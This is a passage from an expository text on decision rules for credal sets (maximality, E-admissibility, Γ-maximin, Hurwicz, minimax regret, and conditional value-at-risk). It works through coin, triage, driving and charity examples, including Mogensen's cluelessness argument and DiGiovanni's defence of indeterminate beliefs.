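If the credal set contains only the two experts' distributions, E-admissibility eliminates T₃, consistent with their shared view that the weather is unrelated to the allergy. If the set must be convex, it also contains the average of the two distributions, under which T₃ is the best plan, so E-admissibility keeps it. Maximality keeps T₃ in either case. Allowing mixtures of T₁ and T₂ does not eliminate it, because no mixture is worth more than 0.55 to both experts.

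The example supports E-admissibility only for someone who agrees that T₃ is absurd. In the averaged distribution the weather and the allergy are correlated, because a sunny day is some evidence that expert 2 is right. A cautious doctor could also want T₃ because it is worth 0.55 whichever expert is right, while each of the other plans might be worth only 0.40.

### The axioms behind the disagreement

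De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, traces the difference between maximality and E-admissibility to one axiom for each rule. The paper starts from a person's choices and does not assume that they have probabilities of any kind. From each finite menu of options, the person rejects some and keeps the rest. Rejecting an option means being convinced that another option on the menu is better, even if the person cannot say which one or by how much.

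De Bock calls a pattern of choices Archimedean if it meets a group of conditions that follow from this reading. For instance, adding the same gamble to every option on the menu must not affect which ones the person rejects. And if one option is strictly better than another, it must still be better after the person pays some sufficiently small fee for it. Both maximality and E-admissibility satisfy all these conditions. They part over two further axioms:

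- *Mixing.* If a person would reject an option when all mixtures were available, they must also reject it when they are not.
- *Binarity.* A person keeps an option on a menu if and only if they would keep it in a choice between it and each rival alone.

De Bock proves that Archimedean choices satisfy mixing exactly when they follow E-admissibility for some set of distributions, and satisfy binarity exactly when they follow maximality for some set. Choices that satisfy both maximise expected utility under a single distribution. Option 5 on the coin shows why nobody with a wider credal set can satisfy both axioms. No single rival beats it, so binarity requires keeping it, but a mixture does, so mixing requires dropping it. For every set with two or more distributions, E-admissibility and maximality select different options from some menu.

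Seidenfeld and colleagues had earlier proposed axioms for E-admissible choice, including one on mixing. They also proved that, under this rule, any two people with different credal sets will choose differently from at least one menu. One menu of the type they use offers the half unit for certain, a bet on heads and a bet on tails. A person who follows E-admissibility will keep the half unit as an option only if their credal set contains p = 1/2 exactly.

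### Computing the survivors

With one coin, checking the two ends of an interval is enough to find a lower or upper expectation. With more states, the usual tool is a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give an example with three states, whose probabilities lie in these ranges:

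p₁ from 0.10 to 0.35
p₂ from 0.20 to 0.40
p₃ from 0.35 to 0.65

One of their options pays 0, 5 and 8 in the three states and has an expectation between 4.3 and 6.45. Another pays 2, 6 and 5 and has an expectation between 4.2 and 5.1. The ranges overlap, so interval dominance does not rank the pair. To find out whether the first option is better throughout, minimise the difference

−2p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃

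over all probabilities that lie in the three ranges and add up to 1. The minimum is 0.05, at (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so the first option is better under every distribution and maximality drops the second.

The amount of computation for each rule depends on how many such programs it requires. For n options, interval dominance requires 2n − 1: one for each lower expectation, then one for each upper expectation except that of the option with the highest lower expectation. Maximality requires up to n² − n, because it may have to compare every option with every other. For 256 options, interval dominance requires 511 programs and maximality up to 65,280.

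Utkin and Augustin, and independently Kikuti and colleagues, showed that checking E-admissibility takes only one program per option. Researchers had expected it to be harder than checking maximality, because it cannot be done pair by pair. The program searches the credal set for a distribution under which the option is at least as good as every rival. If there is none, the option is not E-admissible. For option 5 on the coin, the conditions include p ≥ 0.4125 and p ≤ 0.35, which no distribution can satisfy. Each program is larger than those for maximality because it has a condition for every rival, but 256 options need only 256 programs. Listing all the E-admissible mixtures takes far more work because the search must cover combinations of options.

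In *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) found a faster way to identify maximal options. Their method sorts the options by expected utility under any one distribution from the credal set. The top option is E-admissible, and therefore maximal, so it needs no further check. No option can be worse under every distribution in the set than one ranked below it, so each of the others needs checking only against those above it. This at least halves the maximum number of linear programs, to 32,640 for 256 options, and if only one option is maximal, the method needs 255. In Troffaes's coin example, sorting at p = 0.5 identifies the maximal options in 11 or 12 comparisons.

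The method saves more time by stopping each comparison early. Option g eliminates f exactly when g's smallest advantage over f is above zero. The program can therefore stop as soon as it finds one distribution under which f is better than g, without computing the exact minimum.

Troffaes suggested running interval dominance first, as a quick filter, and then applying maximality to the remaining options. Nakharutai and colleagues tested this on random problems with up to 64 states and 256 options. The filter sped up an older algorithm that solves one large program per option, but it did not help their own method, which was the fastest in every test when run without the filter. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends the same improvements to interval dominance.

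So computing time gives little reason to settle for interval dominance when the full credal set is available. The rule also doesn't work with standard backward induction (solving a sequence of decisions from the last step to the first), while maximality and E-admissibility both do.

### Choosing between maximality and E-admissibility

The Dutch book test, a traditional test of decision rules, does not distinguish these two. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues show that neither rule can lead someone into one by accepting bets that the rule strictly prefers to not betting. Each such bet has a positive expectation under every distribution in the credal set, so the bets combined do too and cannot lose money in every state.

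Bradley prefers maximality, partly because it satisfies union consistency, the principle that a person who would keep an option on each of two menus should keep it when the menus are combined. E-admissibility violates this principle, since option 5 survives against option 2 alone and against option 3 alone, but not against both together. Maximality also eliminates an option only when a single alternative is better under every distribution, and being able to name that alternative is useful to someone who has to explain the decision.

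Defenders of E-admissibility can answer that there is good reason to drop option 5 from the larger menu, because whatever p is, either option 2 or option 3 has a higher expected utility. Leonard Savage, who defended a forerunner of the rule for group decisions in 1954, rejected an option of this kind as superfluous. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that using a suitable random device to choose between options 2 and 3 is worth more than option 5 on both heads and tails.

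Bradley is not persuaded by the argument from mixtures, and calls the mixing axiom "an odd requirement of rationality". It is unclear why an option should be rejected because it would lose on a larger menu that nobody has offered. The strength of this objection depends on the decision. Someone betting on a coin can easily randomise, so the mixtures are available and maximality eliminates option 5 as well. A public body may not be allowed to decide by lottery. In that case option 5 has an advantage, because it guarantees 2.35, while option 2 could be worth as little as 1.20 and option 3 as little as 2.28.

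Maximality can also keep an option because of a very small advantage. If option 5 is removed from Troffaes's coin example, maximality keeps option 4, which it previously dropped. Option 3 is better than option 4 by as much as 1.45 when p is at the top of its interval, but worse by at most 0.02 when p is below about 0.286. E-admissibility still drops option 4, because option 2 is much better than both option 3 and option 4 at those low values of p.

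However, E-admissibility does not always solve this problem. Bradley describes a coin of completely unknown bias and two bets on it. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. If that sum is a penny, the first bet is better unless the probability of heads is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999. Both rules still keep the second bet, because it is better if the coin can never land heads.

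Bradley concludes that surviving maximality is necessary but not sufficient for an option to be a reasonable choice, so the rule only identifies options to avoid. On this reading, which also fits E-admissibility, the surviving options should not be treated as equally good.

Both rules also face a more general objection. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists them, with Γ-maximin, as the main candidates for acting on a credal set, and points out that all three aggregate outcomes by expectation. They therefore treat a safe option and one with widely varying outcomes alike if the expected utilities match, unless the utilities already reflect risk aversion.

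Rules that leave several options also make further evidence harder to value. The value of a test is normally the gain in expected utility from choosing after seeing the result instead of before, so calculating it requires knowing what the person would have chosen without the test. Suppose a test would reveal the coin's exact bias, and that p is in fact 0.4. The test is worth 0.8 units to someone who would otherwise have taken option 1, and nothing to someone who would have taken option 2 or 3. All three options are E-admissible, so E-admissibility alone does not determine which value applies. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all need an added convention for selecting or reporting an option before they can give a test a single value.

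## Rules that always choose: worst case, best case and regret

For the coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, even E-admissibility does not rule out option 1, 2 or 3. Someone who has to take one option needs a more decisive rule. The usual approach is to calculate a single score for each option from the credal set. Because the scores are numbers, any two options can be ranked unless their scores are equal.

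### The worst case

Γ-maximin chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. In the coin example it picks option 5, whose lower expectation is 2.35. In Ellsberg's urn it produces the common choices, bets I and IV, which the unanimity rule does not settle. It never contradicts the unanimity rule, because an option that is better under every distribution in a closed credal set also has the higher minimum. If the credal set contains every distribution, the lower expectation is the worst payoff, and the rule becomes the maximin criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald.

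The best-known justification comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published as a journal article in 1989. Unlike Bewley, who dropped completeness and kept independence, they keep completeness and require independence only when the third option in the mixture has the same value in every state. They also add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which requires that if a person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

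Their own example shows why someone might accept this axiom. An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black seem equally good, and each might have no chance of winning. But a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½,

whatever the share r of red balls. The mixture is a hedge, because each bet does well exactly where the other does badly. Expected utility with a single distribution gives a hedge of this kind no extra value.

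Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume transitivity, continuity and the principle that more utility is better. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy all their axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

The cost is that full independence fails. Bradley explains independence with a fair die and a coin of completely unknown bias. If the die lands even, you win £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whatever you chose. If it lands odd, your choice determines the prize:

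| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| c | £10 | £0 |
| d | £2 | £8 |

The choice matters only if the die lands odd, so it seems you should choose whichever is better in that case. If each pound counts as one unit of utility, Γ-maximin picks d there, because the lower expectation is 2 for d and 0 for c. Before the roll, however, the expectations are 3 + 2p for c and 7 − 6p for d, where p is the probability of heads. The lower expectations are then 3 for c and 1 for d, so Γ-maximin picks c.

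The reply is that c is a hedge, because it pays on heads and the prize for an even roll pays on tails. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging. This reply is fair for someone who can choose only once, before the roll.

### Objections to the worst case

Γ-maximin depends entirely on the most pessimistic distribution in the set. Suppose a firm can store its goods in two ways, in a warehouse whose probability of flooding is completely unknown:

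| Method | Dry | Flooded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 |

Γ-maximin picks B because B's lower expectation is 0.1 and A's is 0. Yet A has the higher expected profit unless the probability of a flood is above about 98.9%.

One answer is that a firm that finds this absurd does not consider a 99% chance of flooding plausible, and should use a smaller set. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set is whatever reproduces the person's preferences, so the set for anyone who prefers A excludes such distributions. A drawback is that the set then reflects the person's caution as well as the evidence, so two people with the same evidence may have different sets.

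The coin example has a milder form of the same problem. Option 3 is better than option 5 whenever p is above 0.35, which covers five-sixths of the interval. Its advantage reaches 0.35 and its disadvantage is never more than 0.07, but Γ-maximin still picks option 5. The rule would switch to option 3 if further evidence ruled out every p below 0.36, so a single expert who insisted on 0.28 could determine the choice.

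Another objection is that Γ-maximin can pick an option, such as option 5, that is best under no distribution in the set. Randomising removes this problem. The mixture of options 2 and 3 that always beats option 5 has the highest lower expectation possible for any mixture of the six options, and it is also E-admissible because options 2 and 3 tie for best when p = 0.4.

### The best case, and weighting the two

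Γ-maximax scores an option by its upper expectation. It picks option 2, whose upper expectation is 2.88, and in Ellsberg's urn it picks bets II and III. Unlike Γ-maximin, it discourages hedging. Tossing a fair coin between options 1 and 2 guarantees an expectation of 2, but Γ-maximax rates this below either option, because each has an upper expectation of at least 2.80.

Little can be said for the rule beyond its consistent optimism. Troffaes considers it appropriate only for someone who wants the most optimistic solution and is willing to ignore other reasonable ones. However, its choice is always E-admissible, since no rival does better under the distribution that gives the chosen option its upper expectation. If even this rule's choices are always E-admissible, then E-admissibility is not much of a recommendation, which weakens the complaint about option 5.

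The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on the worst case,

score of f = w × lower expectation + (1 − w) × upper expectation.

On the coin, the leading options score

option 2: 2.88 − 1.68w
option 3: 2.70 − 0.42w
option 5: 2.35

so option 2 wins if w is below 1/7, option 3 if w is between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 5 if w is higher. In Ellsberg's urn, any weight above one half produces the common choices.

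The evidence does not determine w, and choices may not reveal it either. For bets on a single coin, a weight of 0.75 with an interval from 0.28 to 0.70 gives the same scores as Γ-maximin with an interval from 0.385 to 0.595. An observer who saw only these bets could not tell a moderately cautious person with a wide credal set from a completely cautious person with a narrow one. Someone who has to defend a decision should therefore settle the set from the evidence before discussing how cautious to be.

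Hurwicz's original rule used no probabilities, only the best and worst payoffs. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs a theorem, later refined by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow, showing that four simple conditions are enough to make preferences depend only on those two payoffs. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second is that an option is better than another if its payoff is higher in every state, and at least as good if its payoff is no lower in any state. The third is that it does not matter which state has which payoff. The fourth is that merging two states makes no difference if each option being compared has the same payoff in both.

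Take three states and the options (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0). Each option pays the same in the first two states, so we can merge those states, leaving (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in order, so they are equally good, and so are the original two. Reordering (10, 10, 0) gives (0, 10, 10), which must therefore be exactly as good as (0, 0, 10), although it pays 10 more in the middle state and the same in the others. The conditions therefore contradict the requirement that an option which is never worse and sometimes better must be preferred.

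Using a credal set avoids the most serious form of this problem. If the evidence gives the middle state even a small minimum probability, the lower and upper expectations of (0, 10, 10) are both higher. But the score still doesn't depend on how an option does under the distributions between the extremes.

### Regret

The flood example suggests another remedy. Method B is better in a flood by only 0.1, and A is better in the dry by 9. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same distribution:

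maximum regret of f = the maximum, over all p in P, of [the highest Eₚ(g) on the menu − Eₚ(f)].

It picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. For the warehouse, A's is 0.1 and B's is 9, so it picks A. On the coin, each option's regret is largest at one end of the interval:

| Option | Regret at p = 0.28 | Regret at p = 0.70 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
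| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 1.95 |

The rule picks option 5, narrowly ahead of option 3. Its choice doesn't depend on how good or bad the outcomes are in absolute terms, so a distribution under which every option does equally badly doesn't affect it.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, use a slightly different version. They measure each option's regret against the best option in each state, average it under each distribution, and take the largest average. The benchmark for the coin is 4.1 for heads and 4 for tails, which nobody could achieve without knowing how the coin will land. The scores are higher, at 1.72 for option 5 and 1.75 for option 3, but the choice is the same. With a single distribution, both versions reduce to maximising expected utility.

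The standard objection is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Without option 2, the maximum regret would be 0.10 for option 3 and 0.45 for option 5, so the rule would pick option 3. Adding option 2 changes the choice to option 5, even though the rule does not choose option 2 itself. Bradley compares this kind of reversal to a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak.

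In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake or ten. The customer will tolerate one broken cupcake.

| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot should check. But suppose we add a gamble with twice the stakes of continuing, worth 20,000 or −20,000. The maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999 and that of continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot should now continue. It should not take the new gamble, which has a maximum regret of 20,000.

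Some theorists accept this dependence. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness and that, because robustness depends on the context, robust choices may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, sees such reversals as the way ambiguity shows in behaviour. Someone who minimises regret under a single distribution never displays them.

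Halpern and Leung also show that regret satisfies full independence, provided that every option on the menu is mixed with the same third option. Γ-maximin violates independence but, unlike regret, gives the same ranking whatever the menu. Which failure is worse depends on who controls the menu. Regret is a poor rule for an official if an applicant can change which proposal wins by adding others that nobody would accept. It can also be unclear what belongs on the menu. Halpern and Leung (2016) point out in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that a person partway through a plan may or may not count opportunities already forgone.

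Halpern and Leung (2013) also make extreme distributions matter less by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regret by that weight. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability that they are intact is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weights become 1 and about 0.39. On the original menu of three options, the largest weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot should continue. Without weights, both hypotheses would still count fully, and the robot would stop to check even if it heard that the first 990 were intact.

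### Unknown probabilities and severe outcomes

Like the rules that eliminate options, these all rely on averages. Being cautious about unknown probabilities is different from being averse to severe outcomes, and a person can have either attitude without the other. *Conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, expresses the aversion to severe outcomes. At level τ, it is the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. For a loss L it equals

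the minimum over v of { v + E[(L − v)₊] / τ },

where (L − v)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero if it does not. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the largest possible loss.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, by Timo Löhr, Paul Hofman, Maximilian Muschalik and Eyke Hüllermeier, combines this measure with credal sets. One of its tests concerns hospital triage. Sending a patient with sepsis home costs 20, and sending a healthy one home costs nothing. Intensive care costs 8 for a healthy patient and 2 for one with sepsis. Suppose that a patient has either sepsis or nothing, and that the records contain no septic patient who looked similar. The best estimate of the probability of sepsis is then 0, but the evidence might allow anything up to 20%. Taking the highest cost over the distributions considered gives:

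| Measure of cost | Best estimate only (0%) | Credal set (0% to 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | home 0, intensive care 8 | home 4, intensive care 8 |
| Average of the worst tenth | home 0, intensive care 8 | home 20, intensive care 8 |

Only the combination in the bottom right sends the patient to intensive care. Γ-maximin, at the top right, allows a chance of up to one in five of the worst outcome because the average cost is low. Conditional value-at-risk with the best estimate, at the bottom left, shows no worrying tail risk.

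A defender of expected utility could reply that if 20 understates how bad it is to send such a patient home, the figure should be higher. With any figure above 40, Γ-maximin would choose intensive care as well. The two approaches can therefore lead to the same decision, one by changing the value given to the outcome and the other by choosing τ, and neither number comes from the evidence.

Löhr and colleagues choose the action that minimises the largest value of E[(L − v)₊] over the credal set, so only losses above the threshold v count. They set v using held-out data, aiming for about a share τ of all losses to exceed it. The tail covers the whole population of patients, which prevents small losses for some from offsetting disastrous losses for others.

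Their second parameter, α, controls the size of the credal set. They divide the probability of the observed data under each candidate distribution by the probability under the best-fitting one, and keep the candidate if the ratio is at least α. A higher α therefore gives a smaller set. The familiar rules are limiting cases:

| α | τ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | lowest average loss under the best estimate |
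| 1 | below 1 | lowest conditional value-at-risk under the best estimate |
| below 1 | 1 | Γ-maximin |
| below 1 | near 0 | lowest worst-case loss among outcomes the credal set allows |
| near 0 | any | Wald's rule over all outcomes |

In the full triage simulation, which also included flu, the training data contained only about 6 of the 120 septic patients with one unusual presentation. The combined rule cut conditional value-at-risk from 10.2 to 6.7 compared with minimising average cost under a single estimate, but raised the average cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Sending everyone to intensive care would have given a conditional value-at-risk of 8. Applying the same rule to a single estimate, or to credal sets built from ten neural networks, also reduced the worst costs, but at about three times the average cost, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, so how the set is built apparently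 matters as much as the rule. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the single estimate's conditional value-at-risk fell to 7.4, and the ten-network sets did slightly better than Löhr and colleagues' own (6.36 against 6.49).

In a driving simulation, a car could take a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour. The short route crashed on about 27% of drives but had the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14. The car that maximised expected reward under its best estimates generally took the short route. A car that minimised conditional value-at-risk under the same estimates also took it while it had few observations of the hazard, because a cell with no recorded crash had an estimated risk of zero. The car with credal sets never crashed. With α at 0.15, its sets for a cell with no recorded crash included crash probabilities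 of up to 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

On a larger map, where about 13.5% of drives on the shortcut ended in a crash, the car without credal sets needed 167 observations of each hazardous cell before it reliably avoided those cells. The car with credal sets reliably avoided them from the first observation.

The perfect record is partly due to the set-up. On the small map, the car had 1,000 crash-free observations of every cell on the detour. Even so, the small risks that the data could not rule out added up to a worst-case crash probability of 4.6%. With much less data on those cells, the detour would have looked dangerous too, and the rule could not have identified a safe route.

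Löhr and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied α in tests on medical images. As α approached 0 and the credal sets grew to include every distribution, the predictions approached equal probabilities for all diagnoses, whatever the image showed. This kept the worst losses low but greatly reduced average performance.

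## When the set is too wide for a recommendation

Γ-maximin and minimax regret always choose because they add something to the credal set, such as complete caution or a dislike of regret. The unanimity rule adds nothing, so for some pairs of options it has no answer. It gives no recommendation between f and g when

Eₚ(f) > Eₚ(g) for some p in P, and
Eₚ(f) < Eₚ(g) for some other p in P.

If the set is convex, it then also contains a distribution under which the two options are equally good, and the ranking flips at that point. On a larger menu, maximality leaves a single option only if that option beats each rival under every distribution in the set. (Strictly, the rule also withholds a preference when one option is never worse than the other but sometimes only equal to it. Few people would find that choice hard.)

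If the evidence rules nothing out, the set contains every distribution, including those that make a single state certain. Under such a distribution, the expected difference between f and g is the difference between their payoffs in that state. So f can beat g under every distribution only if it pays more in every state. Someone who knew nothing about a coin could not rank a bet that pays 1,000 on heads and nothing on tails against a certain payment of 1, because the coin might never land heads.

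### The width of the set

Troffaes's coin shows what happens between total ignorance and a single distribution. As the probability of heads rises, the best option changes from 2 to 3 at 0.4, from 3 to 1 at 2/3 and from 1 to 6 at 0.75. The two rules give these results for five different intervals:

| Probability of heads | Width | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.02 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
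| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 0.42 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |

With the full interval, maximality keeps all six options because none pays more than another on both heads and tails. E-admissibility still drops options 4 and 5.

The table also shows that a wide interval can support a recommendation when a narrow one does not. Option 3 is best throughout the interval from 0.41 to 0.66, which is more than twelve times as wide as the one from 0.39 to 0.41. The narrow interval contains the point at which options 2 and 3 change places. Anyone considering paying for more evidence should therefore first work out where the ranking changes, since a much narrower set may be no more useful than the original.

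The flip points also depend on the payoffs. If option 3 paid 0.7 more on both heads and tails, it would be best from 0.26 to about 0.88, and the interval from 0.28 to 0.70 would be narrow enough to recommend it.

A recommendation can be missing whether the stakes are small or large. When the interval is 0.39 to 0.41, choosing wrongly between options 2 and 3 loses at most 0.05 units. With the full interval, option 2 could be worth 4.1 units less than option 6.

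### Unknown long-run effects

If some outcomes are important enough, even a very narrow set of probabilities can contain a point where the recommended option changes. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) argues that anyone trying to do as much good as possible is normally in this situation.

Mogensen's main example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists, who try to direct money where it helps most, generally regard the bed nets as clearly better. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about the total good and follows maximality need not prefer the bed nets.

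The argument assumes that consequences count however distant they are. A music director at the cathedral in Passau reportedly said that he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Some philosophers reply that unforeseeable effects like this one cancel out, since a rescuer has no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great benefactor. That reply is less convincing for bed nets, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects, and those reasons are not symmetrical.

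Preventing child deaths may increase the population, but it may also reduce it, because parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Studies disagree about the size of this effect. A larger population could strain natural resources and wild species more but could also produce more inventions, and the additional lives may be good in themselves. Healthier children may also speed up economic growth. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the chance that humanity dies out.

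Slight changes are enough to matter. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. One life is then worth a change in the risk of about 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose that a gift of $4,500 for bed nets saves one life, and that it raises the risk of extinction by δ compared with the same gift to Make-A-Wish. Leaving aside the value of the wish, the expected advantage of the bed nets, in lives, is

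1 − δ × 10¹⁶,

which changes sign at δ = 10⁻¹⁶. If the evidence allowed any δ between −10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹², the advantage would lie between −9,999 and 10,001 lives. Research that made this range a thousand times narrower would still leave it between −9 and 11.

Mogensen concludes that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value under some distributions in a reasonable donor's credal set and the bed nets under others, so maximality ranks neither above the other. The donor is not indifferent between them, because slightly increasing the gift to one charity would not make that gift preferable.

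The weakest step is the claim that the set must be wide enough to include both kinds of distribution. Mogensen admits that it rests largely on intuition, partly because nobody has a satisfactory account of how wide a set should be for a given body of evidence. One proposal is that the set should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by one equally biased towards the other. The coin's chance of landing on a given side could be anything, but the right probability to assign to that outcome is exactly 1/2.

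Mogensen expects the same result for the other health charities that GiveWell recommends. The problem may also affect projects aimed directly at the distant future, such as reducing the risk of extinction, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims and no prospect of observing the results. Mogensen is more tentative about these projects, and says only that we should be sceptical of claims that they are obligatory.

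### More than two charities

With only two charities on the menu, E-admissibility gives the same result as maximality. On a larger menu it may do better. If bed nets are harmful because they increase the population, then a family planning charity might be better than either. The following figures, which are invented, show how this could work:

| Gift | If population growth is very harmful | If it is very beneficial |
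|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | −99 | 101 |
| Family planning | 101 | −99 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the credal set contains every probability for the two columns. Maximality keeps all three gifts. E-admissibility drops Make-A-Wish, because under every probability at least one of the other two has an expected value of at least 1. A donor could also split the money equally between bed nets and family planning, which would be worth 1 in both columns. If that split is an option, maximality drops Make-A-Wish too.

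The real case is unlikely to be so simple. Mogensen doubts that any alternative has well-established effects on population and no serious side effects of its own. The bed nets also have several possible harms, and a donor would need an alternative for each.

### A defence of indeterminate beliefs

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds an argument for the width of the set, which Mogensen leaves to intuition. Our actions could affect many futures that nobody has thought of. An expected value calculated over the known possibilities omits them, and DiGiovanni argues that we cannot allow for them by intuition precisely enough to rank one strategy above another.

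DiGiovanni's essay *Should you go with your best guess?* gives the more general defence, using the example of campaigning for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it might come too early for the research to apply to the dangerous systems, or only the more cautious developers might obey it. Someone who has thought hard about these points may be unable to say that a pause is more likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe than to increase it, and may not find the two equally likely either. DiGiovanni claims that this attitude can be rational, because any single probability would be arbitrary, but is not certain that it is the right attitude to a pause.

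The boundaries of a set are arbitrary too, so an interval from 0.45 to 0.65 is open to the same objection as a single probability of 0.6. DiGiovanni accepts this, and suggests that our beliefs are too vague for any exact model, but argues that an interval is still less arbitrary than a single number. The boundaries matter most when they lie close to the probability at which the ranking of the options flips. If a pause would do as much good when it helps as harm when it doesn't, the ranking flips at 0.5. Changing the lower boundary from 0.45 to 0.40 then makes no difference, but changing it to 0.51 produces a recommendation to pause.

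Indeterminate beliefs also respond differently to small pieces of evidence. An open letter calling for a pause had nearly 34,000 signatures. Suppose it gains another 6,000, and that this is weak evidence that a pause would help. For someone who had put the probability that it would help at exactly 0.5, any such evidence would tip the decision. Someone with an interval from 0.45 to 0.65 would need the evidence to be more than 1.22 times as likely if a pause would help as if it would not, because only then would the lowest probability rise above 0.5. The new signatures still change every distribution in this person's set, so they have not been ignored.

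This makes some research less useful than it appears. If whether a policy does more good than harm depends on several unknowns, and only some of them can be studied, then resolving those may bring us no closer to a decision.

Critics point out that expert forecasters' precise estimates of political events do much better than chance. *Should you go with your best guess?* quotes one of them, Lewis, who argues that similar thinking should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good. DiGiovanni replies that an interval is not a random guess, so beating chance does not show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. It is also unclear how far success over a few years of politics carries over to the distant future, where no forecaster has a record. And modest imprecision about each step in a chain of events can compound. If three independent steps each have a probability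 between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that all three happen lies between 0.064 and 0.216, so the upper bound is more than three times the lower.

These are good reasons not to apply the forecasters' record to questions about the distant future, but they don't undermine it for questions like those the forecasters answered. A credal set for such a question should be narrow.

### Does maximality permit too much?

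A rule that permits almost any gift to charity looks useless, and some philosophers treat this as a refutation of indeterminate beliefs. DiGiovanni replies that maximality still gives the usual advice about ordinary aims. No plausible probability distribution makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to use the pavement, so the rule clearly recommends the pavement to someone who wants to avoid injury. The problem arises when someone aims to improve everything that will ever happen, because the decision then depends on tiny changes in the probability of enormous outcomes.

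The calculation for the bed nets supports this diagnosis. If the donor cared only about lives saved in the next ten years, the term in δ would almost disappear and the nets would clearly be the better choice. But the reply doesn't much help people who care about the distant future, since they must either accept the lack of guidance or find other reasons for choosing.

DiGiovanni also objects to working backwards from the verdict to the beliefs. That seems right about the credal set, because wanting a clear answer is not evidence about population growth. The objection is less persuasive as a defence of maximality. A decision rule has to be judged partly by its verdicts, and someone who is confident that the bed nets are better can reasonably count the rule's failure to recommend them against it.

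Mogensen has since leaned towards this view. He still thinks that the evidence fails to rule out the distributions that favour Make-A-Wish, but suspects that maximality gives them too much influence over what is permissible. In the coin example, the two endpoints alone determine which options maximality permits. An option that beats another at both 0.28 and 0.70 also beats it at every value in between, so maximality would keep the same four options even if the credal set left out all the distributions in the middle, including those under which option 3 is best.

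DiGiovanni argues that weighting the distributions, so that implausible ones count for less, usually brings back the original difficulty, because evidence that fails to fix a probability will often fail to fix the weights as well. A person forced to guess can always name some weights, but in an unfamiliar field the guess may be no better than chance.

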